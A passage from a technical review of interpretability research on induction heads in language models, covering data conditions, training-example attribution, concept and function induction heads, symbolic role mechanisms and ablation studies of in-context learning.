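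Model size made no significant difference. However, all six Pythia models used the same batch size and context length, so the evidence that size doesn't matter is weakest for the largest models. The formula also can't hold for ever larger batches, because the point of emergence hardly moved once batches exceeded 128 sequences.

The effect of context length seems to contradict the quadratic delay in the minimal model. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with a study by Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer contexts delayed learning in a synthetic recall task. A longer text helps by supplying more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but it also puts more irrelevant tokens between a cue and its earlier occurrence. The benefits appear to outweigh this drawback in ordinary text, whereas adding pairs in the minimal model only adds distractors, because each sequence still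 contains only one question.

### Which data favour the context rule

Training pushes a model less strongly towards copying an answer from the text if the model can memorise that answer. *Birth of a Transformer* shows why with a formula for the gradient, in which each update is proportional to the difference between the predicted and the actual probability. If a stored bigram already gives B a probability of 0.9, the remaining error is 0.1. If the answer changes from text to text among 64 equally likely tokens, a stored table can give B a probability of only 1/64, which leaves an error of more than 0.98 that only information from the current text can remove.

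The text must also repeat tokens in a way that helps predict what comes next. Aoyama and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, followed by a token different from themselves. Reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. Two of the four repeats have the same successor as before (A is followed by B, and E by F), so reliability is 0.5. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the last F has no successor.

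They trained 60 models on artificial sequences, each with a different combination of the two quantities. The sequences otherwise followed the bigram statistics of web text. In the fitted result, the strongest head gives half its attention to the correct position when

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The required reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. Presumably the many unreliable repeats in the second case train the model not to copy, because copying usually gives the wrong answer.

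In another experiment, repetition alone was not enough to produce the induction attention pattern. No head learned it when each new token was drawn independently of the one before it, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying. The spread of token frequencies and whether the data had groups of similar tokens mattered only near the boundary where induction heads begin to form. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in data that, like natural language, had groups of similar tokens and a few very common tokens.

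Changing associations also favour the context rule. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2022 image-labelling study by Chan and colleagues, in which models relied more on context when similar items appeared in clusters, members of a class varied, or class membership changed. All three conditions also reduced learning in the weights. Models showed high levels of both context use and learning in the weights only when a few classes were very common and many were rare.

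The extreme case is a text with its own random table of which symbol follows which. Aoyama and colleagues recount work from 2024 by Edelman and colleagues, who trained models on such texts with two to eight symbols. The best possible prediction then follows from Bayes' rule, which combines what was likely in advance with what the text has shown. If all tables are equally likely in advance and there are $k$ symbols, it is

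$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{n_{AB}+1}{n_A+k}$$

where $n_A$ counts earlier occurrences of A and $n_{AB}$ counts those followed by B. With three symbols, and B after three of four earlier A's, the prediction is 4/7, or about 0.57. An induction head that attends equally to every token after an earlier A reads off 3/4, and the two values converge as the text grows. The models' predictions matched three rules in succession: all symbols equally likely, then the symbol frequencies in the current text, and finally the pair frequencies in that text.

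A model may memorise when there are too few patterns, as the pool-size threshold in the previous section shows, but more variety also gives the circuit more to learn. In *Birth of a Transformer*, learning was slower when the cues changed from sequence to sequence, probably because the matching matrix had to store more tokens. Varied answers were more clearly beneficial. Models trained on answers drawn evenly from all characters also copied well when the answers followed ordinary bigram statistics, while models trained on answers that followed bigram statistics did worse on evenly drawn ones.

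### Tracing the circuit to training examples

These experiments used artificial data or changed whole datasets. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to individual examples in ordinary training text. Their method estimates how a measurement $f$ of one head would change if the training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z)=-\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla f$$

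Both gradients are taken only with respect to that head's weights. $\nabla L(z)$ shows how the example's loss changes with those weights, and $\nabla f$ shows how the measurement does. $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and corrects for some directions being easier to move in than others. For induction heads, $f$ is how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences.

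Such scores are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. In the smallest model, they scored about a million training sequences from the period when an induction head formed, then selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. Ignoring the selected sequences during training delayed the head's formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same to randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect. The results were similar in the larger models and for previous-token heads.

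Many of the top examples were highly repetitive XML, LaTeX or program code, and some were meaningless strings. Repetition alone didn't fully explain their effect, because duplicating the selected examples helped more than duplicating other text with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and similar entropy and subject area.

Chen and colleagues also ranked examples by matching alone, meaning whether the head attended to the right position. The examples this ranking selected had a weaker effect than those chosen by the whole head's contribution to the output. This agrees with the clamping experiments, where copying had to be learned as a separate part. The comparison is between two ways of ranking examples, so it doesn't measure how much of the delay in ordinary training comes from copying.

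The influential examples were spread evenly through the period studied rather than clustered around the moment when induction scores rose, and examples from earlier or later steps worked as replacements. The head continued to develop when the experimenters ignored a random 95 per cent of examples between steps 1,400 and 1,500. Models with deleted or duplicated examples eventually reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuit forms through steady accumulation and that repetitive text mainly speeds up the process. This fits the toy model, in which constant pressure on parts that multiply together produces a sudden drop in the loss.

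To test whether structure or content matters, Chen and colleagues had another language model extract about 900 templates from the most influential examples and write programs that generated new text from them. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent in all four models. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, they only inspected the top examples and did not retrain. These examples included lists of similar phrases and tables of months, which suggests that heads in larger models may respond to repeated structure as well as exact repeats.

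### When a stored pair and the context disagree

A model keeps what it has memorised when it learns the context rule. In *Birth of a Transformer*, models learned the general bigram statistics before they completed the induction circuit, and both then contributed to the same logits.

Suppose a model has learned that "Obama" follows "Barack" with probability 0.9 and "Smith" with probability 0.001. The prompt is a story about a man called Barack Smith, and it ends in "Barack". The induction head attends to "Smith" and adds $s$ to its logit, which multiplies the odds of "Smith" against "Obama" by $e^s$. The learned odds are 1 to 900, so "Smith" becomes more likely than "Obama" only if $s$ is greater than about 6.8.

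| Added to the logit of "Smith" | Probability of "Smith" | Probability of "Obama" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a working induction head can be outweighed. A long text can also change the answer by drawing some of the head's attention away from "Smith". If the head adds 8 to the score for "Smith" when all its attention is on that position, it adds only 6 when 0.75 of its attention is there, and "Obama" again has the higher score.

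If the same cues always take their answers from the context, a model can avoid the conflict by leaving those cues out of its stored table. When any token might be a cue, the model has to choose between the context and the table case by case. The models in *Birth of a Transformer* often followed the induction head, but tended to follow the stored statistics when the copied token was already among the likeliest continuations. Late in training, the induction head's output matrix and the feed-forward layer both drifted from the simple associations they had learned earlier. The researchers suggest that the feed-forward layer had begun to use the induction head's output to choose between the two sources.

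Further training can also change the outcome of this competition. Singh and colleagues cite their 2023 finding that a model can learn to use the context and then lose that ability if training continues long enough.

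## How models write a substitute instead of a copy

An induction head can attend to the right position and still promote a different token from the one it finds there. The simplest way to do this is to store the substitution in the head's OV circuit. In the four-letter alphabet of the first section, a head that always promotes the next letter, and A after D, has the matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

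Each column of $P$ stands for an attended letter and each row for a predicted one, so the first column maps A to B. $P$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column. This head was among the earlier examples of the eigenvalue copying score. It scores 0 because its eigenvalues, $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$, add up to 0.

For any permutation matrix, the copying score is the share of tokens that the head copies. A head that swaps A and B but copies C and D scores 0.5. A score of 0 isn't enough to identify a substitution, because a head with random effects on the logits also scores about 0. A researcher who suspects a particular substitution $P$ can undo it by calculating the score of $P^{-1}M$ instead of $M$. If the head only makes that substitution, the result is 1.

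A head with a fixed map can't apply a new rule from the prompt. If the prompt's examples pair each letter with the one before it, the right response to D is C, but this head still promotes A when it attends to D. A second head could store the backward shift, and the model could use the examples to choose between the two heads, but this works only for rules the model has already stored.

A model can do more than plain copying by moving a word's meaning and choosing its form later, adjusting an answer it has already computed, or using the examples to decide which position to copy from. Researchers have found evidence of all three.

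### Moving a meaning instead of a token

Heads that copy one token at a time are poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues searched four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights for heads that move a whole word at once, which they call concept induction heads.

One of their examples is "waxwing", which a model may read as the three tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random string followed by "w". In the corrupted prompt, other tokens replace the whole first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers saved one head's output at the last random token of the clean prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. They then measured the probability of "ax" one position later.

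A head that copies single tokens would promote "w" at the patched position. If the patch makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably moved information about the whole word. The concept copying score averages this increase over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and terms:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[P(c_2\mid\text{patched})-P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted})\Big]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word. A token copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the next token. The two scores identified largely different heads. As a control, the researchers measured the second token of random strings, where the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words.

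A single head has a tiny effect. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B has a score of 0.0011, about ten times that of the runner-up. The score is useful for ranking heads, but the evidence that the heads matter comes from changing many of them together.

The two groups also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama 2 7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Earlier studies found that models tend to gather information about a whole word at its last token. The division isn't perfect, and some heads attend to both tokens.

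To test what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and a second list to complete, which contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the first ten. They then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each type. In Llama 2 7B, the results differed clearly between the head types.

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
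| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Exact copies of random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Exact copies of English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by token or by meaning. The separation was weaker for single-token words and in Pythia 6.9B, where ablating token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two types of head may not have fully separated in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion.

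With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B no longer repeated a sentence exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and it dropped a clause. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression with the same result. The other models' rewritten code was not equivalent to the original, so models without their token heads often preserve only the gist.

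Patching gives more direct evidence that concept heads carry meaning. The researchers ran a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian and saved the outputs of the top concept heads at the last token. They then inserted these outputs into the model's run on a second prompt, for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", Llama 2 7B tended to write the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8 per cent of the model's total.

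The target language comes from a different set of heads. Todd and colleagues had earlier identified function vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model tended to keep the German word's meaning but write it in English. This helps explain why "house" in the first section became "casa" or "maison" depending on the preceding word pairs. Later layers presumably combine the meaning from the concept heads with the language from the function vector heads to produce a word.

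The division between concept heads and function vector heads isn't complete. In both Llama models, the same head scores highest on both measures. Patching the function vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one also failed to change the output language to Italian. The experiments don't show how later layers turn a meaning and a language into particular tokens.

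### Adding an operation to an existing answer

Translation relies on word meanings the model has already learned. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a substitution that contradicts what the model has learned. They gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. A model that follows the examples answers 7.

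In their main test, the operands and answers ranged from 0 to 999. The correct response never appeared as the answer to an example, so the model couldn't succeed by copying an earlier answer. All six models picked up the rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

Ye and colleagues traced the computation in Gemma 2 9B with path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets an inserted value affect everything that comes later. Path patching limits its effect to a chosen destination, such as the final logits or the values of one later head. The researchers ran the model on the shifted sums and replaced one head's output with its output on ordinary sums. They measured the effect as

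$$r=\frac{F_{\text{patched}}-F_{\text{shifted}}}{F_{\text{shifted}}-F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where $F$ is the logit of the ordinary answer, 6, minus the logit of the shifted answer, 7. An $r$ of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and −100 per cent means that it fully restored ordinary addition. Working backwards from the logits, they found three groups of heads. The table numbers the model's 42 layers from 0.

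| Heads | Layers | Where they write | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 previous-token heads | 29–38 | Answers in the examples | The "=" just before |
| 6 function induction heads | 25–39 | The final "=" | Answers in the examples |
| 4 consolidation heads | 40–41 | The final "=" | The "=" itself and the start of the text |

In the explanation Ye and colleagues propose, the early layers compute 2 at "1+1=", but the next token is 3. A previous-token head at the 3 attends back to the "=" and records the discrepancy between 2 and 3. At the final "=", the early layers compute 6, and the function induction heads retrieve the discrepancy and write "+1", so the model outputs 7. Like an induction circuit, this circuit links a previous-token head to later heads, but it transfers an operation instead of a token.

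The strongest function induction head, in layer 39, had an $r$ of −27 per cent. The circuit doesn't fully explain where all six heads get their information, because one is in layer 25, before any of the eight previous-token heads, and so can't use their output.

Ablation shows that Gemma 2 depends on the six heads to solve shifted sums. Given 16 examples, it got 86 per cent of the sums right. Replacing the six heads' outputs with those from ordinary sums reduced accuracy to 0, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Zero ablation and mean ablation had the same effect, while replacing six random heads changed little.

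The evidence that the circuit is sufficient is weaker. In the full model, $F$ is 7.17 on ordinary sums and −1.26 on shifted ones. With the heads outside the circuit knocked out, it is 0.56 on shifted sums, so the circuit recovers

$$\frac{7.17-0.56}{7.17-(-1.26)}=78.4\%$$

of the change. But 0.56 is still above zero, which means that the circuit alone slightly favours the ordinary answer on average. Adding six weaker heads raised the figure to 89 per cent. By the same formula, this corresponds to an $F$ of about −0.3, enough to favour the shifted answer.

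### How several heads make up "+1"

To see what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues added its output to a prompt with no arithmetic, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and measured how each digit's logit changed. They tested the six function induction heads and three more whose effects had been too small for the original list. Each head contributed a different part of "+1". The table uses invented sizes to show how four of the effects they observed can combine when the input is 3.

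| What the head does | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the next digit | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Promotes all larger digits | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Suppresses the input digit | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppresses the digit before it | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Together, the effects give 4 a lead of 3 over the input digit, though no single effect gives it a lead of more than 1. Some heads also changed their output with the rule. When the examples were off by two instead of one, a head in layer 25 contributed much more. By contrast, a head that always suppresses the input digit is useful for any shift.

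On the same simple prompts, the combined effect of the consolidation heads was to promote the input digit and suppress the next one, which opposes "+1". Ye and colleagues think these heads may weigh the two possible answers against each other, but say their exact role is unclear.

The researchers found similar circuits in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, although the consolidation heads in Mistral were less distinct. In Llama 2, the combined effect was closer to "+2" than "+1", which may explain why the model got only 6 per cent of the shifted sums right with single-digit numbers. Llama 2's function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, so they don't overlap with the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues found, which also carry information about the task but are all before layer 20.

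### Ciphers and base-8 addition

Gemma 2 uses the same heads for shifts that involve letters. Ye and colleagues tested Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of two turns c into e. They also tested multiple-choice questions in which the examples gave the letter after the correct one. Ablating the six function induction heads lowered accuracy to 36 per cent on the cipher and 12 per cent on the questions. Ablating the three weaker heads as well reduced both to about zero.

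Gemma 2 performed well only with shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13, so the mechanism doesn't make the model good at ciphers in general. A shift of 13 is ROT13, a cipher long used on the internet, so the model may have learned it in training.

Base-8 addition shows a similar limit. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so some sums look the same as in base 10 and others need a correction. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 examples and 100 test prompts of each type.

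| Type of sum | Base 10 | Base 8 | Correctly adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry in base 8 | 60+16=76 | 60+16=76 | 93 |
| Carry in base 8 only | 13+35=48 | 13+35=50 | 16 |
| Carry in both | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 | 14 |

A model that left every base-10 answer unchanged would score 100, 0 and 0. Gemma 2 sometimes added 2 to the last digit when it should have, but usually didn't, and it occasionally made a correction when none was needed. Ablating the function induction heads removed all the corrections. This suggests that the heads can supply a shift but that the model hasn't learned when to apply it. If a test reported only overall accuracy, this partial shortcut could look like some understanding of base 8.

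Training on two versions of addition may not be enough to produce the mechanism. In a preliminary experiment, Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on prompts with five examples each. Half the prompts used ordinary sums and half used sums that were off by one. The models answered about 54 per cent of the ordinary sums and 42 per cent of the shifted sums correctly, roughly what they would get by ignoring the examples. Models trained on ordinary and off-by-two sums gave off-by-one answers about three quarters of the time when tested on off-by-one prompts, so they seem to have averaged the two tasks.

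### Choosing a token by its role

Some rules depend on which tokens repeat rather than on what the tokens are. After "cat map cat, ink oak ink, sun pen", the next word should be "sun". After "cat map map, ink oak oak, sun pen", it should be "pen". An ordinary induction head can't solve either prompt, because it has no earlier "pen" to match. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B on these patterns, ABA and ABB, using tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. After two examples, the model completed 95 per cent of the patterns correctly.

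They propose a mechanism with three stages:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third token of each example attend to its earlier copy. They write whether that copy was in first or second place, but not which token it was. This gives the third token a role, A or B.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third token of each example and read its role. They predict that the missing token has the same role.
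- In late layers, retrieval heads look for the token with that role in the unfinished example and promote it.

When a prompt gives two ABA examples followed by "sun pen", the second stage predicts "role A" and the third finds "sun". The retrieval head copies the token it attends to, so this isn't substitution by the strict definition. The rule determines which position the head copies from. The mechanism can therefore handle arbitrary tokens, as long as they appear in the prompt.

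Yang and colleagues tested these stages by patching between pairs of prompts. Shortened to one example, a pair might be:

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat map cat, sun pen | ABA | sun |
| map cat cat, pen sun | ABB | sun |

The third token is "cat" in both prompts, but its role differs. If a patch from the second prompt into the first carries only the role, the first prompt should now follow the ABB rule and continue with "pen". This is a strong test because "pen" is the correct answer to neither prompt. A patch that carried the answer itself would leave the prediction at "sun". The score is how much the patch raises the lead of "pen" over "sun":

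$$s=\big(f_{\text{patched}}(\text{pen})-f_{\text{patched}}(\text{sun})\big)-\big(f(\text{pen})-f(\text{sun})\big)$$

where $f$ gives the logit of a token. The effect appeared in early layers at the third token of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. These are the places where the first two stages should write. To find the third stage, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped only the two tokens of the unfinished example. Patching then had its effect at the end of the prompt in later layers.

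Individual heads fitted the same account. The heads with the largest effects in each stage attended mostly to the predicted positions, and more sharply in the second example than in the first. Symbol abstraction heads produced similar outputs for the same role, even when the tokens differed, while retrieval heads produced similar outputs for the same token. Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads differed from ordinary induction heads. Feucht and colleagues describe the symbolic induction heads as function vector heads under another name.

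### When training produces roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the same two patterns, with one example per prompt. Their models developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two stages. At the end of the prompt, the two tokens of the unfinished example initially occupied separate directions of the residual stream. Over later layers, the model appeared to rotate these directions according to the rule, so that the unembedding could decode the right token. The evidence for this rotation is the geometry of the vectors and the results of classifiers trained on them, which is less direct than the patching evidence for the symbol abstraction heads.

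To test whether a model relied on roles, Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the third token separately for ABA and ABB examples. They then subtracted one average from a prompt's vector and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which this changed the prediction to the other rule's answer.

| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
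| Training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The model with 100 tokens and two rules still answered new prompts correctly. It relied on token statistics instead of roles, so correct answers on this task aren't enough to show that a model represents roles. With much longer training, its flip rate rose sharply, although its accuracy was already high.

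This kind of solution doesn't seem to require attention. Flip rates stayed at 100 per cent when Li and Webb forced the query, key and value matrices to be identical, and plain feed-forward networks showed the same signs of using roles. This is consistent with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that such networks fail on template tasks with unseen tokens, because Li and Webb's models had seen every token in training.

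### Learning substitutions from ordinary text

Each of these tasks has a simple rule. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn many arbitrary substitutions at once from ordinary text. They replaced a fixed share of the vocabulary in a prompt's texts and left the answers unchanged. In a set of film reviews, for example, every "love" might become "today" while the labels stayed "positive" and "negative".

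In the reversible version, a token always gets the same replacement, and no two tokens share one. In the irreversible version, the same tokens change, but each occurrence gets a new random replacement. Both versions make the text equally unfamiliar. A model can use the unchanged words and the format of the prompt to recognise a task it knows from training, but that should help equally in both. Only the reversible version contains a consistent substitution to learn, so Fang and colleagues treat the difference in accuracy between the two versions as a measure of learning from the prompt.

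They swapped only tokens of similar frequency and left punctuation and special tokens unchanged. They also chose examples containing the replaced tokens of the test text, so the model could see how those tokens were used. The table shows the gain from the reversible version in percentage points, with 20 examples per prompt.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
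| Film reviews | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Sentence completion | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Pronoun resolution | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent for reviews. The last two tasks are harder to compare because Fang and colleagues replaced a smaller share of the vocabulary in them. For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, the gain rose from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. The gain was largest when the cipher replaced about half of the vocabulary. A model has little to learn from a few replacements, and too many leave it without enough clues in the text. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B model in both versions, but the gap between the two versions was no larger.

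The gap is good evidence that models learn something from the prompt, but not necessarily that they decipher the text. If "today" replaces "love", it will occur mostly in positive reviews. A model can learn that "today" indicates a positive review without ever linking it to "love". The irreversible version also removes this clue, so comparing the two versions can't show which explanation is right.

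Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by reading out Llama 3.1 8B's predictions from its intermediate layers, using 30 common words and their substitutes. As the prompt went on, the model came to rank a consistent substitute above the original word in places where the original would have stood. Random replacements showed no such trend. This fits the idea that the model deciphers the substitution, but simple repetition could also contribute, because a consistent substitute appears many times in the prompt and the original word doesn't. The study didn't identify which heads were responsible.

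### Tests on new token pairs

A substitution involves two pairs of tokens. Suppose the prompt is "A C … A" and the correct answer is D, because the head writes the next letter. One pair is the cue and the attended token, A and C. The other is the attended token and its substitute, C and D. In the notation used earlier for copying, a fixed substitution is

$$W=\sum_k u_{\pi(k)}e_k^\top$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the substitute for token $k$. As with copying, the circuit can work even if A and C never occurred together in training. But if the embeddings are perpendicular, the model must learn the term that turns C into D from examples of that substitution.

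The experiments on concept heads test only the first kind of new pair. Random tokens precede each word, so the combination of cue and word is almost certainly new. But the translations come from a bilingual word list, and the models had probably seen most of them in training. Copying random tokens is a better test of new pairs, but the models rely on token heads for that.

ICL Ciphers creates new pairs of the second kind by using a random mapping between thousands of tokens, which is very unlikely to have occurred in training. But the model only has to read the substitutes and output an ordinary label, so the test doesn't show that it could write them.

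Function induction comes closer, because the model must write an answer that doesn't appear among the examples' answers. Ye and colleagues consider off-by-one addition unlikely or very rare in training text, but they didn't exclude it from training. The heads also depend on the order of numbers or letters, which the model already knows. These experiments give no evidence that the heads could learn an arbitrary substitution, such as a random pairing of words.

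Induction over roles has the strongest evidence. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows some 16 billion ordered pairs, so most of the random pairs that Yang and colleagues used were probably rare or absent in training. Li and Webb deliberately excluded pairs from training. In one version of their experiment, half the tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. The test reversed the roles, so every test example began with an ordered pair that had not begun any training example. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies passed.

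## How much of in-context learning depends on copying

In-context learning is when a model uses the text in its prompt to get better at a task, without any change to its weights. In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models. Exact copying can't explain all in-context learning, because models also give answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. The strongest form of the hypothesis therefore includes circuits that work like the induction circuit but match approximately. Given "A′ B′ … A", where A′ resembles A, such a circuit predicts a token B that resembles B′. For example, if a French text contains "trois chats", a head at "three" in the English translation could attend to "chats" and promote "cats".

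### Six arguments for the hypothesis

The paper measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training and then stayed there, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion weights. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about $e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$ times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

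| Argument | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads form just as the token-loss difference jumps | All sizes above one layer |
| Architecture | Smeared keys shift both changes together | Small |
| Ablation | Without induction heads, the token-loss difference shrinks | Small |
| Examples | Some induction heads also translate or match patterns | Up to 13 billion weights |
| Mechanism | The weights show how the circuit copies, and the same steps could match on meaning | Traced only in small models |
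| Extrapolation | Small and large models look alike on the shared measurements | Large, by analogy |

Only the ablations show directly what a trained model loses without its induction heads. In small models with no feed-forward blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference came from these heads. In small models with feed-forward blocks, the paper describes the ablations as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main cause. It has no ablations of its large models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there depends mainly on correlation. Other circuits that link heads across layers might form at the same time as induction heads and, in large models, contribute more to in-context learning.

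The examples come from a model with 13 billion weights. One head copied text literally and scored 0.89 for copying. Another helped to translate between English, French and German. On repeated random tokens it attended to the right position even more reliably than the first, but its copying score was only 0.20. A third gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category in an artificial classification task. These examples show that one head can do both exact and approximate matching, but without ablations they don't show how much the model depends on such heads.

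Feed-forward blocks can matter even for literal copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of several small models and measured how well they completed repeated sequences. The damage clearly exceeded that from 24 random heads in OPT 125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 models. Removing the whole feed-forward block in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia 70M, removing the block lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

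The comparison is uneven because a feed-forward block is much larger than a single head. The block also can't supply the input to a head in its own layer, so the damage may come from later heads that use the block's output, or from a general disruption of the model. The result still shows that a large effect from ablating an induction head is not evidence that attention accounts for most of in-context learning.

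### Few-shot tasks and the heads that carry the task

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, for few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives a few worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and the model has to answer a new case. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, cite a 2024 study by Crosbie and Shutova in which ablating induction heads significantly reduced few-shot accuracy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. With ten examples in the prompt, ablating one induction head had little effect, but ablating more than three left the model effectively unable to detect the target patterns. The study also found that ablating induction heads easily breaks this model, so general damage may explain part of the loss.

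Yin and Steinhardt also saw few-shot accuracy fall when they ablated induction heads, but they attribute most of the fall to function vector heads, whose outputs carry information about the task. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer.

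Of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, seven had no head in the top 2 per cent on both the induction score and the function vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function vector score. So an experiment that removes many induction heads is likely to remove some function vector heads too.

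Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads intact, and vice versa, to separate the effects of the two. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt.

| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads only | Little more damage than random heads in models above 1 billion weights | Larger fall in models above 345 million weights |
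| Function vector heads only | Large fall | Smaller fall in the same models |

### Why the ablation studies disagree

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper. Induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than function vector heads do, but they affect few-shot accuracy less. The token-loss difference may not fully capture in-context learning, since in the 2022 paper's data a two-layer model scores about as well on it as a model with 13 billion weights.

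Crosbie and Shutova did measure few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain their result. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some of the heads removed in earlier studies performed both functions. The two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-weight model, but the gap widened as models grew.

How much in-context learning depends on copying should also vary with the task. In experiments by Song and colleagues, removing induction heads hurt performance much more when prompts used symbols instead of ordinary names and categories.

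However, the method of choosing heads favours function vector heads. Their score measures how much a head improves answers on few-shot tasks, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced but did not remove this advantage by ranking heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. They also left the heads that do both jobs intact, so it remains unclear what those heads contribute by induction.

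The balance between the two types also depends on how a model is built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models that apply 36 layers to each token and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with about 3 billion weights. The second, a grown model, started with four layers and gained the rest during training through repeated duplication of blocks of layers. The third, a looped model, ran the same eight layers twice, so it had 28 distinct layers.

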